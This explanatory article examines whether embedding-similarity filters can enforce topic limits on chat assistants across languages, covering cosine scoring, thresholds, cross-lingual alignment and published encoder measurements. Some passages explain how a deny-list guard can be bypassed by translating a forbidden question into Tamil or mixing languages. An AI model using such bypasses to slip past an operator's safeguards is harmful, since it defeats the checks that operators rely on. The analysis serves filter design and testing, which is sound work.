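# Whether embedding similarity can enforce topic limits across languages

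## How a similarity filter decides what is on topic

Many organisations run chat assistants that should answer questions on only one subject, a restriction called a topic limit. A bank, for example, may want the large language model behind its help page to discuss cards, loans and savings accounts, but not recipes. One reason for a topic limit is cost. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, who work on an assistant for questions about Japanese export controls, point out in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* that outsiders could otherwise use the underlying model for free. Vetting every query with a large model would bring back much of that cost, so operators often use a smaller program to screen queries before they reach the large model.

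A similarity filter is a program that stores a set of example questions and measures how closely each new query resembles them in meaning. It refuses the query when the similarity score falls below a fixed threshold.

Suppose the bank's staff wrote their examples in English and chose a similarity threshold that worked on English queries. A customer then writes in Tamil to report a stolen card. The message may not share a word, or even a letter, with any stored example, so a keyword list would not recognize it as on topic. The similarity filter might still recognize it, because it compares embeddings of the messages instead of their words.

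### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) called an embedding. Developers train encoders to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. A multilingual encoder places texts from many languages in one shared space, so the Tamil message and an English question about stolen cards should end up close together.

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent encoder from Google. The encoder splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token that takes the surrounding tokens into account. It then averages these vectors, converts the average into 768 numbers and rescales the result to length 1. A five-word query and a long paragraph therefore each become one point on the same sphere, and only the direction of the vector carries information.

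The usual score for two embeddings is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so it drops out when both lengths are 1. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. (Unrelated texts often score well above 0 in practice, because many encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow part of the space.)

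A toy encoder with three numbers per text is enough to see the arithmetic. Say that the bank has two approved questions, and that the encoder gives them these vectors, invented for the example and all of length 1:

- "How do I block a lost card?" has the vector $\mathbf{e}_1 = (1, 0, 0)$.
- "What interest does a savings account pay?" has the vector $\mathbf{e}_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$.

The English query "My card has been stolen" gets the vector $(0.96, -0.28, 0)$. Its similarity to the card question is $0.96 \times 1 = 0.96$. Its similarity to the savings question is $0.96 \times 0.8 - 0.28 \times 0.6 = 0.60$. A query about how long to cook lentils gets $(0, 1, 0)$, which scores 0 against the card question and 0.60 against the savings question.

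### From a score to a refusal

The whole procedure takes four steps:

1. The operator collects $N$ example queries, and the encoder turns them into embeddings $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_N$. This happens once, in advance.
2. When a user writes, the same encoder turns the query into an embedding $\mathbf{q}$.
3. The filter compares $\mathbf{q}$ with the stored examples and computes a single score $S(\mathbf{q})$.
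4. If $S(\mathbf{q})$ is below the threshold $T$, the filter refuses the query. Otherwise the query goes on to the language model.

Designs differ mainly in step 3. One option is to score the query by its nearest example:

$$S_{\text{near}}(\mathbf{q}) = \max_i \, \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}_i)$$

The other is to average the examples into one vector, the centroid, and compare the query with that. Rzepka and colleagues built their filter this way:

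$$\mathbf{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad S_{\text{cent}}(\mathbf{q}) = \cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{C})$$

When all embeddings have length 1, the centroid score equals the query's average similarity to the examples, divided by the length of $\mathbf{C}$. That length is the same for every query, so a centroid filter sets a minimum average similarity. The nearest-example filter requires only one good match. A query that repeats an approved question word for word scores 1 under the nearest-example rule, but it can score much lower against the centroid of a varied list.

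Now bring in Tamil. Suppose the toy encoder gets the meaning of the Tamil queries right but tilts them along the third axis, which none of the English texts use. The stolen-card query in Tamil becomes $(0.768, -0.224, 0.6)$ and the lentil query becomes $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$. The scores are then:

| Query | Nearest-example score | Centroid score |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen card, English | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Cooking lentils, English | 0.60 | 0.32 |
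| Stolen card, Tamil | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Cooking lentils, Tamil | 0.48 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.7, both rules sort the English queries correctly. In Tamil, the nearest-example rule still works, but the centroid rule rejects the customer's query about a stolen card. The tilt lowers every Tamil score by a fifth, and the query's centroid score was already closer to the threshold. Lowering the centroid rule's threshold to 0.5 would fix the problem in both languages, but the bank would need to test some Tamil queries to know that the change was necessary.

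Rzepka and colleagues set the threshold $T$ using 86 on-topic questions and 86 off-topic ones. They chose the value that classified the most of these 172 questions correctly. This is a sensible method when there is little data, but it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad and assumes that half the queries are off topic. The 86 on-topic questions also make up the centroid, so each one scores a little higher than a fresh question would. All 172 questions were in Japanese, so no other language influenced the threshold.

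### Allow lists, deny lists and the two kinds of error

The bank's examples form an allow list of what the assistant may discuss, and the filter refuses whatever is too far from them. An operator can also store a deny list, with examples of what the assistant must not discuss, and the filter then refuses whatever is too close to those. Some filters use both lists. The documentation for WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, a commercial nearest-example filter, describes a separate threshold for each. The guard blocks a prompt if no allowed phrase is similar enough or if any denied phrase is too similar.

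A filter makes a false refusal when it blocks a query within the topic limit, like the stolen card query above, and a false acceptance when it lets through a query outside the limit. Raising the threshold of an allow list reduces false acceptances but increases false refusals, and lowering it does the opposite.

A change of language causes different errors depending on whether the filter uses an allow list or a deny list. If Tamil queries score lower against English examples than equivalent English queries do, an allow list will refuse too many legitimate Tamil questions, while a deny list with the same encoder will miss forbidden ones. Customers whose legitimate questions are refused will probably complain. A deny list that has stopped working in Tamil generates no complaints, so the operator may not find out for a long time.

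Translating the examples is an obvious remedy, but its effect depends on the scoring rule. Under the nearest-example rule, an extra Tamil example can raise a query's score but never lower it, so an allow list will produce fewer false refusals and possibly more false acceptances. Under the centroid rule, adding Tamil examples moves the centroid, so some English queries that used to pass may fail.

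### How encoders learn to match translations

Developers have to train an embedding model to give a Tamil sentence and its English translation similar embeddings. They usually do this with parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two or more languages.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, describe the simplest version, the Google encoder LaBSE. They started from a language model with prior training on text in many languages and then trained it on translation pairs in batches of 4,096. For each sentence $x_i$ in a batch, the encoder should give its true translation $y_i$ a higher similarity than any of the other 4,095 translations, which serve as wrong answers. The training loss puts a number on how far the encoder falls short of this:

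$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq i} \exp\big(s_{ij} - (s_{ii} - m)\big)\Big)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between sentence $x_i$ and translation $y_j$ (so $s_{ii}$ belongs to the true pair), and $m$ is a margin, set to 0.3. The loss subtracts the margin from the true pair's similarity during training, so the true translation has to score well above the others. Feng and colleagues also apply the same loss from translation back to source. Training that pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart is called contrastive training.

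The formula contains only differences between similarities, so adding the same constant to every similarity in the batch leaves the loss unchanged. The loss trains the encoder to score the right translation well above the others, but it does not directly fix what that score should be. This doesn't matter for a search engine that only ranks results, but it does for a filter that compares each score with a fixed threshold.

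Later encoders use the same idea but train on more kinds of text pairs. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Microsoft's multilingual-E5 encoders were first trained on about 1 billion text pairs, of which 160 million are translations. Most of the others match a title with its article, a comment with a reply or a question with its answer. *M3-Embedding* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger share of translations for its encoder, BGE-M3, with 391 million of the 1.2 billion pairs in the first stage. The second stage, which refines BGE-M3 on smaller and cleaner data, uses mostly English and Chinese, with 1.1 million English pairs and about 387,000 Chinese pairs, compared with roughly 130,000 from the multilingual sets. Both families therefore treat a question and its answer as similar, not just a sentence and its translation. This suits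 search but makes a score of 0.7 harder to interpret.

Training data is also uneven across languages. LaBSE's developers mined 6 billion translation pairs from the web and capped each language at 100 million, but many languages had far fewer. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026), IBM's report on its current encoders, describes a similar gap. IBM trained the underlying language model on more than 200 languages, and the encoders can embed text in any of them, but only 52 received explicit retrieval and cross-lingual training pairs. An operator who sees "200+ languages" on the label would still need to check whether Tamil is one of the 52.

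Both older families remain in use. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) evaluates BGE-M3 and a version of multilingual-E5, and *Less is More* (2026) still treats multilingual-E5 as a solid baseline for search across languages. An operator choosing an encoder at the end of 2026 would also consider newer ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* and Cohere's *Embed 5* are commercial services that each cover over 100 languages, while Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* is open and covers 94. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presents another open family, from Nvidia.

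Schechter Vera and colleagues added small penalties to EmbeddingGemma 2's training loss, explicitly with threshold-based tasks in mind. The penalties apply when a matching pair scores too low or a deceptively similar wrong answer scores too high. A second added term pushes the embeddings of random pairs of texts towards right angles, which should bring the scores of unrelated texts closer to 0. Both changes should make a fixed threshold more meaningful, but only measurement can show whether it means the same thing in Tamil as in English.

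### Query filters and retrieval filters

The filter described so far compares a user's query with example queries and decides whether the assistant should respond at all. Many assistants also use embeddings later, to find material for the answer. The operator stores the embeddings of its documents, the system picks the passages most similar to the query, and the language model writes its reply from those passages.

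This step can enforce a topic limit too. The operator can instruct the assistant to answer only from the passages it receives, and can discard passages that score below some minimum. This creates a retrieval filter, so the assistant should not answer questions about lentils if the bank's documents contain nothing about them. Chen and colleagues define the retrieval task so that the query and the documents may be in different languages, as when a customer writes in Tamil to a bank whose documents are all in English.

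Query filters and retrieval filters use the same encoder and similarity formula, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other, because retrieval usually depends on rank. If every English passage scores 0.2 lower against a Tamil query than against the same query in English, the ranking does not change, and a system that takes the top five returns the same passages. With the same drop, a query filter with a threshold of 0.7 may refuse every Tamil query. A retrieval filter with a minimum score has the same problem.

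The texts also differ, since a query filter compares one short question with another, whereas retrieval compares a short question with a passage that might answer it. Some encoders process the two sides differently. For example, EmbeddingGemma 2 takes a short label before each text stating the text's role, and in retrieval the query and the document get different labels. A threshold tuned for one of these comparisons may not be right for the other.

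### The question in testable form

For a language $\ell$ and an allow list with threshold $T$, the two error rates are

$$\text{FR}_\ell(T) = P(S < T \mid \text{on topic, in } \ell), \qquad \text{FA}_\ell(T) = P(S \geq T \mid \text{off topic, in } \ell)$$

where FR is the share of on-topic queries that the filter refuses and FA is the share of off-topic queries that it accepts. The operator decides how much of each is tolerable. A bank might put up with 5% false refusals and 10% false acceptances, say. The question is then whether a single $T$ keeps both rates within those limits in every language the assistant serves. In practice it is often narrower: does the particular $T$ that somebody tuned in English do so?

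Testing whether a similarity filter can enforce topic limits across languages requires both on-topic and off-topic queries in each language. If the Tamil queries were all off-topic, a filter that refused every Tamil message would look perfect because it would make no false acceptances.

A single threshold can fail across languages in two ways. In a score shift, each language has a workable threshold, but the thresholds differ. This happened in the toy example, where all the Tamil scores moved down together. The operator can fix a score shift by finding a new threshold, or one for each language. In a loss of separation, on-topic and off-topic queries in some language receive overlapping scores, so any threshold strict enough to block the recipe queries also blocks too many of the queries about stolen cards. No choice of $T$ fixes this, so the operator needs different examples, a better encoder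 or another method.

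## What the geometry allows

An encoder may place a Tamil question about a stolen card closer to the bank's English example than any other Tamil text is. That is enough for searching a collection of Tamil texts, but not for filtering. The filter compares every query with the same threshold, so the Tamil question also has to score higher than English questions about recipes.

### Weak and strong alignment

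Cross-lingual alignment is how closely an encoder places translations of the same text. *LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two degrees. An encoder has weak alignment if, for any text in one language, the nearest text in another language is the most relevant one, such as its translation. It has strong alignment if all relevant texts are nearer than all irrelevant ones, regardless of language. Under strong alignment, an English sentence is closer to its Tamil translation than to an unrelated English sentence.

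An encoder can have weak alignment without strong alignment. Roy and colleagues trained several versions of mBERT, a multilingual language model from Google, to match questions with answers. They trained one version on pairs in 11 languages, with each question and its answer in the same language. When all the candidate answers were in the question's language, this version's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking correct answers first, was 0.85, just short of the best version's 0.86. With candidates in all 11 languages at once, it scored 0.23, the lowest of any version, because it ranked wrong answers in the question's language above right answers in other languages. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) also describes this version as strongly biased towards the question's language but still weakly aligned.

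Roy and colleagues trained another version on questions and answers in different languages, and it scored 0.66 on the mixed collection. It scored only 0.79 when the candidates matched the question's language, so the better alignment somewhat reduced performance within each language.

Embeddings taken from a language model without further training are often not strongly aligned across languages. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) reports that in 36.2% of comparisons across 18 languages, a sentence's embedding was closer to that of an unrelated sentence in the same language than to that of its translation.

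A threshold shared across languages requires something close to strong alignment. If every query is scored against one English example, on-topic Tamil queries must score above the threshold and off-topic English queries below it, so relevant Tamil texts must be nearer to the example than irrelevant English ones.

A filter needs less than strong alignment in that it can tolerate a few errors and only has to separate topics, not find the best answer. But it also needs one threshold that works for all its examples, which strong alignment doesn't guarantee because it only compares distances from the same text. Say that on-topic queries score 0.9 and off-topic queries 0.7 against the card question, but 0.6 and 0.4 against the savings question. Both examples rank the queries correctly, yet no single threshold suits both. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*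 (2026) has a stricter definition, in which texts with the same meaning must outscore other texts by a minimum margin. This doesn't guarantee a shared threshold either, since both examples here have the same margin of 0.2.

### A model with three parts

A simplified model shows how much language can affect the scores before a shared threshold fails. It is an illustration and does not describe any particular encoder. Suppose that every embedding is the sum of three independent parts:

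$$\mathbf{e} = \sqrt{a}\,\mathbf{u} + \sqrt{b}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{language}} + \sqrt{c}\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{topic}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the same for every text, $\mathbf{v}$ depends only on the language, and $\mathbf{w}$ depends only on the topic. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the $\mathbf{v}$ vectors of different languages are also at right angles. The weights satisfy $a+b+c=1$, so the embedding has length 1 too.

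Let $r$ be the topical similarity of two texts, meaning the cosine between their $\mathbf{w}$ vectors. Multiplying out the two embeddings gives their similarity scores:

$$s_{\text{same language}} = a + b + c\,r, \qquad s_{\text{different languages}} = a + c\,r$$

A pair in two languages therefore loses exactly $b$, whatever the texts are about.

Now suppose that the bank stores only English examples. On-topic queries have topical similarity $r_{\text{on}}$ to them and off-topic queries have $r_{\text{off}}$. The filter has to accept on-topic Tamil queries, which score $a + c\,r_{\text{on}}$, and refuse off-topic English queries, which score $a + b + c\,r_{\text{off}}$. A shared threshold $T$ must therefore satisfy

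$$a + b + c\,r_{\text{off}} \;<\; T \;\leq\; a + c\,r_{\text{on}}$$

The other two groups need no extra condition. On-topic English queries score even higher than on-topic Tamil ones, and off-topic Tamil queries score even lower than off-topic English ones. A suitable $T$ exists only if the left side is smaller than the right side, which simplifies to

$$b < c\,(r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}})$$

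The inequality requires a change of language to move the score less than a change of topic does. It holds for both scoring rules. Under the nearest-example rule, $r$ is the topical similarity to the closest example, and under the centroid rule, it is the average topical similarity over the whole list.

### Two worked cases

Set $a = 0.4$, $r_{\text{on}} = 0.7$ and $r_{\text{off}} = 0.2$, and compare an encoder that has a small language part with one that has a large language part:

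| Query, scored against English examples | Small language part ($b=0.1$, $c=0.5$) | Large language part ($b=0.3$, $c=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| English, on topic | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| English, off topic | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Tamil, on topic | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Tamil, off topic | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With the small language part, the inequality holds, since 0.1 is less than $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Any threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.75 sorts all four groups correctly. But an operator who tests only in English will find that thresholds up to 0.85 also work, and will have no reason to prefer 0.70 to 0.80, even though a filter set at 0.80 refuses every query in Tamil.

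A threshold at the midpoint between the two English scores, 0.725, works in both languages here. In general, the midpoint works in both only if $b$ is no more than half of $c\,(r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}})$. A higher threshold, set to keep out off-topic English queries, works in both only for a smaller $b$.

When the language part is large, the inequality fails because 0.3 is more than $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. English recipe questions score 0.76 and Tamil questions about stolen cards score 0.61, so any single threshold that admits the Tamil questions also admits the English ones. Separate thresholds still work, for example 0.80 for English and 0.55 for Tamil. The encoder distinguishes the topics equally well in both languages, scoring on-topic queries 0.15 higher than off-topic ones.

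### Anisotropy and the shared part

The weight $a$ stands for anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow part of the space. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it in three language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. Ethayarajh found averages well above 0 in almost every layer. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last layer. A high score may therefore not show that two words are alike. If random pairs average 0.99, a pair that scores 0.95 is less alike than the average random pair, so Ethayarajh subtracted the random average before interpreting any score.

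*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports the same crowding in models for images and audio, so the properties of language cannot fully explain it.

Encoders for comparing sentences also have a shared part, but its size varies widely. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. Without a shared part, the vectors would largely cancel out and average close to zero. Among five encoders that Ren and colleagues compared in detail, the average vector's length ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. The square of this length is the expected similarity of two random sentences, so unrelated English sentences would score about 0.04 with one encoder and 0.72 with another. Ren and colleagues also found that the average vector barely changes from language to language, which suggests that most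 of it is the shared part rather than the language part.

In the three-part model, the shared part has a simple effect. Let $s_0$ be the score that two texts would get if the encoder had no shared part and the language and topic parts filled the whole embedding in the same proportion. Then

$$s = a + (1-a)\,s_0$$

A larger $a$ raises all the scores and squeezes them together, but it never changes their order. Tacheny (2026) points out in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* that any strictly increasing change to the scores preserves the order. A filter therefore makes the same decisions if the operator changes the threshold in the same way. Anisotropy also can't break the inequality, because it shrinks $b$ and $c$ by the same factor.

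A larger $a$ makes the threshold harder to choose. If $a$ rises from 0.4 to 0.9 in the encoder with the small language part, and $b$ and $c$ stay in the same proportion, the thresholds that work in both languages run from 0.933 to 0.958 instead of from 0.60 to 0.75. A threshold of 0.70 copied from the old encoder would accept everything in both languages.

When Ren and colleagues removed the shared direction from the five encoders, average benchmark scores changed by less than 0.7 percentage points. We would expect this if the shared direction mostly shifts similarity scores without reordering them.

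Some encoders have a worse kind of crowding, in which a few directions hold most of the variation between texts. This can reorder the similarity scores, because variation along those directions may be unrelated to meaning. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found this crowding in nine of 19 encoders. Removing the ten most dominant directions in those nine raised the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the reference labels from 0.324 to 0.417, but the same step slightly harmed the other ten encoders. Most of the encoders trained for similarity were among those other ten, so the problem mainly concerns operators who take embeddings directly from a general language model. Parupudi tested mostly English encoders and did not test matching across languages.

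### Opposite effects on allow lists and deny lists

The language part lowers Tamil scores, so an allow list refuses too much and a deny list blocks too little. This happens, for example, when the encoder with the large language part is used with a threshold of 0.80, which works in English.

If the English examples form an allow list, the filter refuses the Tamil question about a stolen card, because it scores only 0.61.

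If the English examples form a deny list, the same scores lead to the opposite decisions. A forbidden question in English scores 0.91, and the filter blocks it. The same question in Tamil scores 0.61 and gets through, so anyone who can translate the question can avoid the filter. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would catch the Tamil question but also block harmless English queries, which score 0.76.

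A guard that uses both lists, like WSO2's, would block every Tamil prompt at this threshold because none would pass the allow list. This hides the deny list's failure. If the operator then fixes only the allow list, such as by adding Tamil examples, forbidden Tamil questions that resemble an allowed topic will start to get through.

### Score shift and loss of separation

The encoder with the large language part has a score shift. Tamil scores are 0.30 lower than English scores, but on-topic and off-topic queries remain just as far apart. The model suggests several repairs besides a separate threshold:

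- The operator can store the same examples in Tamil. Under the nearest-example rule, Tamil queries then score 0.91 on topic and 0.76 off topic, exactly like English queries, and one threshold serves both languages.
- The operator can subtract the language part. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, estimate it by averaging the difference between the embeddings of translated passages and their originals. In the model this difference is the same for every passage, so subtracting it turns a Tamil embedding into the English one.
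- The operator can rescale the scores for each pair of languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) sets the typical score of unrelated sentences to 0 and that of translations to 1. In the model these two scores are $a$ and $a+c$ for a pair in different languages, so the rescaled score is simply $r$.

Subtracting and rescaling both require the system to know which language a text is in, and so does a separate threshold.

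In a loss of separation, the encoder captures the topic of Tamil texts less well. Suppose the topic part has weight $c$ in English but only $c'$ in Tamil. The difference between on-topic and off-topic Tamil queries, scored against English examples, is then

$$\sqrt{c\,c'}\,(r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}})$$

A threshold separates two groups of queries well only if the gap between their average scores is large relative to the spread within each group. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each group's average. With $c = 0.5$, the averages of the two English groups are 0.25 apart, or five standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between them misclassifies 0.6% of each group. If $c'$ is 0.08, the averages of the two Tamil groups are only 0.10 apart, and a halfway threshold misclassifies 16% of each group.

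An operator who wants no more than 5% false refusals in Tamil would have to accept 36% of the off-topic queries. Keeping false refusals at 5% and false acceptances at 10%, the limits suggested earlier for the bank, requires the on-topic and off-topic groups to be at least 2.93 standard deviations apart, but they are only two apart. Rescaling the scores cannot increase this separation. Adding Tamil examples doesn't help in this model either, because the difference between the groups falls further, to $c'\,(r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}}) = 0.04$.

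*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) found signs of such a weakness in an older multilingual encoder. Random pairs of Wikipedia sentences had an average similarity of 0.17 in English and 0.59 in Swahili. If unrelated Swahili texts score 0.59, a shared topic can raise the score by at most 0.41, about half as much as in English. In the model, when the bank's examples are in English, this would make the gap between on-topic and off-topic queries about 30% smaller for Swahili than for English. Whether on-topic and off-topic scores would overlap depends on how much they vary.

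### Where the model is too simple

In the model, a change of language is a constant shift, and several studies partly support this. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, subtracted each language's average embedding from its sentences. With XLM-R, a multilingual language model, this raised the accuracy of finding a sentence's translation from 88.3% to 92.3%. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) likewise concludes that languages occupy similar regions after this kind of centring. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when Libovický and colleagues instead fitted a linear transformation to a small set of translations. Such a transformation can stretch and rotate the space as well as shift it, so the difference between languages must be more than a constant shift.

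*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) measured how much variation in embeddings a constant shift leaves out. The study analysed the embeddings of 101 basic concepts, such as water and night, in 135 languages, using a translation model from Meta. After removing the overall average, Mathewson attributed 44.7% of the variation to the concept and 25.7% to the language. The remaining 29.6% came from particular combinations of concept and language, which the three-part model omits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly distinguishes a stable offset for each language from the movement of individual items when their language changes. Translation also changes the wording and how the text is divided into tokens, so not all of this movement is due to language itself.

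The model also treats all pairs of languages alike. Libovický and colleagues found that the average embeddings of languages mostly group by language family, so related languages share some of their language part. If they share a fraction $q$ of it, the condition for a common threshold becomes

$$b\,(1-q) < c\,(r_{\text{on}} - r_{\text{off}})$$

With the large language part, English examples could then serve any language with $q$ above 0.5. Results from Roy and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained one version of mBERT only on English questions and answers, then placed one correct answer among candidates in 11 languages. Mean average precision was 0.61 for English questions with German answers, but 0.06 for Arabic questions with Chinese answers. A successful test in German is therefore weak evidence that a topic limit will work in Tamil.

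Many people mix languages within a query, which the model doesn't cover. *When Does Mixing Help?* (Zhu, Huang and Kan, 2026) found that queries mixing English and Chinese lie close to the straight line between the embeddings of the two single-language versions. If the same holds for Tamil, an on-topic query halfway along the line would score 0.82 with the large language part, compared with 0.61 in pure Tamil. A customer could then get past the threshold of 0.80 by replacing some Tamil words with English ones. Mixed queries may score lower than the straight line predicts, though. *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that mixing English with other languages, both closely and distantly related, reduced performance across models and tasks. In the worst case it mentions, a reranking score fell from 60.17 to 25.75 when the text mixed Japanese and English.

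The two worked cases use only average scores. With the small language part, thresholds from 0.60 to 0.75 seemed to work in both languages. If the scores vary with the same standard deviation of 0.05, the bank's limits on errors leave a much narrower range. The threshold must be at least 0.664 to keep false acceptances in English to 10%, and at most 0.668 to keep false refusals in Tamil to 5%.

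## How close translations are in practice

Researchers measure how strongly language affects real encoders by embedding parallel text and checking how similar each sentence is to its translation. The results depend heavily on where the embeddings come from. A filter would normally use an encoder trained for similarity, but many studies take embeddings from inside a general language model trained only to predict words, and those embeddings group much more strongly by language.

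### Trained encoders

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, describe a system that Singapore's government uses to detect harmful text. They compared several encoders for it, using English sentences from RabakBench, a set of Singaporean safety tests, and a language model's translations of them into Malay, Tamil and Chinese. These are the average cosine similarities between the English sentences and their translations for four of the encoders, all trained for similarity:

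| Encoder | English–Malay | English–Tamil | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.759 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.809 | 0.696 | 0.740 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.797 | 0.641 | 0.692 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.645 | 0.351 | 0.661 |

Tamil scores lowest with every encoder. If these averages held for the bank, an approved English question asked in Tamil would score 0.64 against the original with BGE-M3 and 0.35 with embed-v4.0, whereas the same question asked in English would score 1. With a threshold of 0.7, the Tamil question would be refused with either encoder. Only the Snowflake encoder's Tamil average is above 0.7. Most real queries only resemble an approved question, so they would score lower still. Banking questions may score somewhat higher than these sentences, though, because the slang and abuse in them are hard to translate.

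*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) most often ranks BGE-M3 first at matching French sentences with their translations. Matching depends only on how a translation's similarity ranks against that of other candidates, so this result does not show that translations would pass a threshold of 0.7.

### Low similarity and a good classifier

In the finished system, Tan and colleagues fed the embeddings into a small neural network trained to label texts as safe or unsafe, instead of using a similarity threshold. Its 26,207 training texts were mostly in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, which mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. None were wholly in Tamil, so the classifier had to apply what it learned from English and Singlish to Tamil.

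They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the classifier catches most unsafe texts and raises few false alarms:

| Encoder | English–Tamil similarity | F1, Singlish | F1, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | below 0.641 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.696 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.641 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.739 | 44.6 | 41.7 |
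| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.351 | 61.1 | 3.8 |

OpenAI's encoder produced the best classifier even though it places Tamil and Malay translations further from the English than BGE-M3 does. The Snowflake encoder has the highest similarity between translations and the English, but it produced one of the weakest classifiers. Tan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's embeddings capture finer distinctions because they are longer, at 3,072 numbers each. Length can't be the whole explanation, because embed-v4.0 uses 1,536 numbers and did far worse in Tamil than BGE-M3, which uses 1,024.

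The three-part model offers another explanation. In it, translations have a similarity of $a + c$. Compare two invented encoders, with the same topical similarities as before (0.7 for on-topic queries and 0.2 for off-topic ones):

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part, $a$ | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Language part, $b$ | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Topic part, $c$ | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of translations, $a + c$ | 0.85 | 0.60 |
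| Gap between on-topic and off-topic queries | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Most of encoder A's 0.85 comes from the part that all texts share, which makes it appear better aligned than encoder B, although encoder B carries much more information about the topic. A trained classifier gives each direction in the embedding its own weight, so it can rely on the topic part and largely ignore the language part. Cosine similarity can't do this, so encoder B's large language part lowers the score of every Tamil query against an English example.

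Neither encoder supports using one threshold for all languages with English examples, because the language part is larger than the topic gap in both. With a separate threshold for each language, encoder B would be the better choice, although an operator who chose by translation similarity alone would pick encoder A.

A very low similarity between translations still suggests that a classifier may work poorly. With embed-v4.0, the classifier hardly worked in Tamil, where the average similarity of translations was only 0.351, though in Singlish it worked about as well as it did with Cohere's older encoder.

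### Languages with little training data

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 trained encoders on more than 275 languages, including some with very little text. Each test pairs an English sentence, such as "The doctor believes the treatment works", with a version that has one change of meaning, such as a negation. An encoder passes if it places a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Random guessing would pass half the time.

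Accuracy was generally higher for languages with more training data. Its rank correlation with the amount of text in CC-100, a web collection used to train several of the underlying language models, was 0.77 on one set of translations and 0.73 on another. For one encoder whose developers published the details, the amount of data in the later contrastive training predicted accuracy better than the amount in the first stage. Accuracy was lower for languages whose words the encoder splits into many small pieces. An operator can check how much training data a language has and how the encoder splits its words before collecting any test queries.

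The test requires finer distinctions than a topic limit does. A bank's filter doesn't need to tell "My card works" from "My card doesn't work", because both are on topic. An encoder that fails on such pairs in Burmese may still recognise that a Burmese question is about cards. The results are therefore better evidence of which languages a filter may handle poorly than of how many errors it would make in them.

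### Embeddings from general language models

The 36.2% figure in *Steering beyond Language*, for unrelated sentences that outscored translations, comes from LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model from Meta. The researchers did not train it to produce embeddings. They prompted it to give each sentence's meaning in one word and used its internal state at the end of the prompt as the embedding.

In a test of 1,500 groups of translations in 18 languages, a sentence had an average similarity of 0.797 to its translation and 0.763 to an unrelated sentence in its own language. Translating a sentence therefore changed its embedding almost as much as replacing it with an unrelated sentence in the same language.

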